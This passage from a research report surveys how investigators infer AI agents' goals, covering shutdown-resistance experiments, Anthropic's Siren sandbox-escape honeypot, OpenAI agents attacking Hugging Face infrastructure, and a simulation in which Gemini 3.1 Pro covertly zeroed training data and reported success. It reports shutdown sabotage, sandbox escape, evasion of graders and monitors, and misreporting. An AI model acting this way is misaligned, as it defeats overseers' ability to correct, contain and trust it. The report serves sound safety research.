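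The agreement left out three topics that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Because of these exclusions, METR could study what the agents were trying to do in this attack, but not whether they would pursue the same goals elsewhere.

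The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request data. OpenAI used its right to redact and also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased others and marked places where it was unsure what the original meant. Outside readers therefore rely on METR's wording for much of the evidence about motive. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

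METR states that, except where noted in its report, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The published reports give some support to this. METR's explanation of the attack differs from OpenAI's, even though OpenAI reviewed METR's drafts and had control over the text.

The lack of access to the main model is harder to make up for. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal research model, which the company deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not rerun the test with the main model, tell it that a correct flag was enough to pass, and see whether it still tried to break into Hugging Face.

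## Tests that tell one suspected goal from another

In a discriminating test, an investigator lists the explanations that fit an agent's actions, finds a condition under which they predict different actions, and reruns the agent many times under that condition. The rerun that METR could not carry out would have been such a test. Reruns can rule out explanations that a log leaves open, but they can't single out one goal without further assumptions, for the mathematical reasons given earlier.

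### Making the explanations disagree

The agent that rewrote a test file and then restored it could have had at least five kinds of reason for doing so. The table gives an invented example of each, with a change to the set-up that would test for it.

| Explanation | In this case | Change to the set-up | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | The agent wants faulty code to reach users | Make the fault very easy to fix | It still leaves the fault |
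| Cheating for score | It wants a pass by any route | Tell it that a separate, hidden set of tests decides the score | It stops editing the visible tests |
| Misread instructions | It thinks it may change the tests | Tell it that the tests are correct and must stay as they are | It stops editing them |
| Imitation | It copies what programmers often do when debugging | Tell it about the hidden tests | It goes on editing |
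| Plain error | It mistook the test file for the source file | Give the two files very different names | It edits the source file |

One change to the task is rarely enough to tell two goals apart. An agent that wants a pass by any route might still obey an order to leave the tests alone, because it expects to lose marks for disobeying. The hidden tests are more useful because they remove the benefit of editing the visible tests without forbidding it. The investigator should write down the predictions for each goal before the reruns, since it is easy to find a goal that fits any result afterwards.

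Cherep and colleagues describe a case from robotics in which a simple oscillator that ignores its sensors competes well with learned walking controllers on the usual benchmarks. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the learned controllers get much worse and the oscillator keeps working. The benchmark scores did not show this difference.

The closer the explanations' predictions are, the more reruns an investigator needs. Suppose one explanation predicts edits in 50% of runs and another in 10%. An investigator could do 20 runs and take edits in six or more of them as support for the higher figure. This rule gives the wrong answer about 2% of the time if the higher figure is true and about 1% of the time if the lower one is. If the predictions are 50% and 40%, similar accuracy takes about 400 runs.

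### Models that resisted shutdown

Researchers have argued since July 2025 about an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave AI models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt included the words "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

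Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that shut down could not finish its problems. Palisade then tried clearer prompts, which reduced the sabotage but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite being told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their results from 1,000 runs under each condition:

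| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of the shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, a true failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely.

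DeepMind's measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted a run as a failure if Gemini did anything, such as reading a file, before running the command that triggered the shutdown. The 7% pass rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. In some failed runs, Gemini ran no command because it mistakenly thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions also told it which command to run.

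Three explanations make different predictions about these experiments:

| Condition | Survival motive | Drive to finish the task | Unclear instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task | Resist | Resist | Sometimes resist | Many models resisted |
| Instructions put shutdown first | Resist | May resist | Comply | Full compliance at DeepMind; 47% resistance from codex-mini at Palisade |
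| Shutdown follows the task | Resist | Comply | Comply | Full compliance |
| Shutdown is permanent for the model | Resist more | No change | No change | More resistance at Palisade; none at DeepMind |

Compliance with shutdown after the task was finished is the best evidence against a strong survival motive. A model with such a motive would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the last problem as before it. DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule out a mild preference for survival that a clear request overrides.

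DeepMind's test with permanent shutdown is less informative than it looks, because the researchers added the threat of replacement only to a prompt that already produced full compliance. A modest effect would have been easier to see with the earlier warning, under which Gemini failed to comply 16% of the time.

When Palisade told models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, every model it tested resisted substantially more. This fits a survival motive, but the models may also have been imitating a character who fights to stay alive. Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional.

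A reader who commented on Schlatter and colleagues' post proposed instead that these models act as if a hidden grader will score the current task. To test this, the reader rewrote the prompt as scoring rules that gave a model points for allowing an announced shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. When the prompt also included a line like Palisade's "you will never run again", no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. The reader had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3's results are the fairest test of the idea.

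Palisade's researchers have since agreed that much of the behaviour comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, and they say they never claimed a general survival motive. They do not accept that unclear instructions explain all of it, and the evidence supports them. Some models subverted the shutdown even after being told very explicitly what took priority. Palisade also found more sabotage when it moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions more weight. DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than its own, which suggests that the exact wording matters more than whether a person would find it clear.

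People disagree about whether a drive to finish tasks is reassuring. In the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that stopping a shutdown to finish a task is the worrying pattern, because a model could use the same reasoning in pursuit of almost any goal. On this view, compliance shows only that an explicit instruction currently matters more to the model than finishing the task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that reasoning about the task is enough to explain the results, so the experiment is not evidence of a more general tendency. They disagree mainly about what more capable models will do, which these runs can't show.

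Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. An instruction to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction" reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

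Thorstad cautions that this is one study of one task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the result, but the 67% figure is hard to explain by an ambiguous prompt.

Fortune (2026) describes newer University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, which a drive to finish one's own task does not obviously explain. The researchers suggest that the models may imitate the human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. One way to test these explanations would be to replace the threatened model with an ordinary program and see whether the protection stops.

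### The same test in a production harness

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from its products instead of the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and does not give the number of runs or name the model alongside the result.

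The drop shows that the model's behavior depends heavily on circumstances. It counts against the idea that the model attacks outside systems whenever it can, but it fits several other explanations. The Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, so an agent that had misjudged what was allowed would behave better. An agent that cared only about its score might also behave better if it expected to lose marks for breaking an explicit rule. An agent with a harmful goal might hold back if the setting looked closely watched.

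OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together. Testing the old harness with the new prompt, and the new harness with the old prompt, would show which mattered. Removing one sentence of the prompt at a time could then help show which sentences had an effect.

A 100-fold reduction can still leave many incidents. If agents compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs before the change, they would do so in 0.2% afterward, or 20 runs out of 10,000. In July, a single agent's discovery often helped many others.

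Two further findings favour a drive to finish the task. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as their tasks got harder and as they reasoned more. It also describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, although the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, took control of the machine and changed the time. There was no answer to steal, so a wish to find solutions online can't fully explain such behaviour.

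### Siren: bait outside a weak sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment by Anthropic. Claude models were given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something helpful placed outside, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. News reports call this a honeypot, a security term for bait that reveals who takes it.

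*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Siren study used 26 weakened environments, more than 1,700 fixed scenarios and six models without their usual product safeguards. No prompt gave the agent permission to leave. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) says that a second, hardened sandbox surrounded each weak one to protect real systems.

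Anthropic scored three things separately: whether the agent reached or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found, and whether that use went beyond any reasonable reading of the task, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The four newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. A log that recorded only boundary crossings would have made the newest models look much worse than their later behaviour justified.

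Changing one part of the set-up at a time gave some evidence about why agents reached outside.

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | At most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that granted broad authority over the machine, or that called for a thorough search | Down 23–26 points in five of six models |
| Add a tool for reporting problems with the sandbox | Down 7–33 points |
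| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its limits | 68–96% less likely |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on each action | Remains in 0–3.7% of scenarios |

Pressure made little difference, so the agents probably did not leave because they were desperate to meet a deadline. Wording that seemed to grant permission had a much larger effect. Many agents may have taken a broad instruction literally. The reporting tool probably helped because it gave agents an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task.

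Misreading does not explain Mythos 5's 25.8%, because misaligned use is defined as going beyond any reasonable reading, but the figure depends on what the scorer considers reasonable. The same difficulty arose with AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when AISI published the exact prompt. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) concludes that the models found loopholes in the rules instead of breaking them. AISI could test this by closing the loopholes and rerunning the exercise.

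Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models do better. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers think training examples about respecting boundaries may have helped. Anthropic warns that the rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models and do not estimate how often agents escape in ordinary use.

### What chain of thought adds to system records

System records show what an agent did, and its chain of thought may contain a reason. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. Its colleagues were planning an experiment that would remove parts of a model related to introspection. Gemini had objected, but the project's leader had overruled it and restricted its posting rights.

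A good system log would show that the agent put a file where the training job would load it in place of the approved data. A saved copy would show that the file contained only zeros, which made the experiment ineffective. These records alone would not rule out a mistake or a leftover from a trial run. In its chain of thought, however, the agent had reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, and continued, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It then reported a successful run and did not mention the replacement until the project leader asked direct questions.

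An explicit plan that matches the actions that follow is strong evidence of a goal, but the absence of a plan is much weaker evidence against one, because models often leave out what influenced them. Chen and colleagues measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These percentages may be quite different for the agents of 2026, because both models date from early 2025 and a long attack probably requires more written reasoning than a quiz question.

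A model's stated reason may also have had no influence on its actions. In one chain of thought from the shutdown experiments, a model mentioned how simple the maths problems were, but when Palisade tried harder problems, the rate of resistance showed almost no change. Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be even less reliable. When Schlatter and colleagues asked models to explain their actions, one answered, "I followed the developer instructions to override shutdown", although its instructions had been the opposite.

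Smith and colleagues think that labels based on chain of thought are sound for current models but may not remain so. OpenAI's experience supports the first point, since its agents wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. If developers train models against what monitors find in their reasoning, the models may learn to leave it out.

Chain of thought is most useful as a source of explanations to test. DeepMind's researchers noticed that whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance warning, its chain of thought mentioned finishing its task or saving its progress. When they changed the instructions to remove that concern, the resistance disappeared. This change in behaviour is better evidence of why Gemini had resisted than the chain of thought that suggested the experiment.

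### Labelling deception and probing internal states

Developers want a detector that recognises deception from a model's text or internal activity. To test one, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples do not yet exist. The most important kind of deception is strategic, where the model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. This can be hard to distinguish from the learned reflex described earlier.

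Researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. This could have been either a plan to hide information or a learned habit of criticising some applicants. One possible test is to tell the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries. A model that was hiding nationality might start to mention it, while one acting from habit would keep describing applicants the same way.

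Role-play and beliefs that shift with the prompt also make deception harder to label. A model that deceives inside a story may be following an instruction to play a role, and a model that contradicts what it wrote in another conversation may be honestly reporting a different belief.

Arghal and colleagues combined probes, which are small classifiers trained to read particular information from a model's internal activity, with controlled changes to the mazes an agent had to navigate. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the agent's performance, so it was not relying on a fixed habit such as preferring to go right. In another test, the maze had two equally short routes to the target, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs, although an agent pursuing only the target would have had no reason to prefer that route.

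Before the agent reasoned about a move, the probes could read broad information about the maze and plans several steps long. Afterward, the agent's internal activity was more focused on the next move. A probe applied only when the agent acts could therefore miss a longer plan. The researchers also knew what information to look for and could check the probes' results against the maze. An investigator looking for an unknown goal would have neither advantage.

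### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise that a rerun is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini often produced text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the runs in which it received no advance warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of those in which it was warned and failed to comply. Some of its resistance may have been an attempt to solve what it took to be a puzzle.

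Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better or worse. Schlatter and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study in which models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that the situation was real. In Lynch and colleagues' simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean anything.

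An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can be dangerous. In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation. An agent that attacks what it believes is a practice target has a different intent from one that knowingly attacks a company, even if the network logs are the same.

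Models do not always write down their suspicions that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect these suspicions from internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model then scored how strongly the evidence connected test awareness to a concrete choice. By this measure, test awareness influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema finds Anthropic's wording unclear and points out that the company says little or nothing about how the behaviour changed. Without that information, 43% could mean that the audit is badly misleading or that test awareness makes little practical difference.

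The same problem affects explanations of why newer models behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a report by AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

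Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by making the scenario more realistic while keeping the same opportunities for harm. As the signs of a test disappear, the newer models should behave worse if recognition is responsible, and about the same if training is. Records from ordinary use would also help because nobody staged those situations, although an agent can still wrongly suspect a test.

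### From anecdotes to rates

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they warn that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes.

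Cherep and colleagues recount Morgan's old rule in psychology that nobody should attribute behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. The primatologist Frans de Waal also warned that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. An investigator who follows only Morgan's rule could dismiss a real plan as a habit.

Single cases are still useful. Palisade's researchers defend demonstrating that a behaviour can occur, but accept that this is not enough to understand its cause. Lynch and colleagues present their transcripts as examples that help others measure similar failures. They searched deliberately for bad behaviour, so the transcripts alone can't be used to estimate how common it is.

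To estimate that, Lynch and colleagues ran the sabotage scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, which puts its true rate in that scenario between about 34% and 74%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did, but a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. These ranges do not account for mistakes by the AI judge that classified the runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models, because they developed the scenario using only some of the models.

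Repeated runs also show how much one model's behaviour can vary. In another of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked for a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run it sent investors a misleading notice and later deleted the record of the payment. In another it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors after the founder told it to stop. Someone who read only one transcript could have taken the model for an accomplice, a careful employee or a whistleblower, depending on the run.
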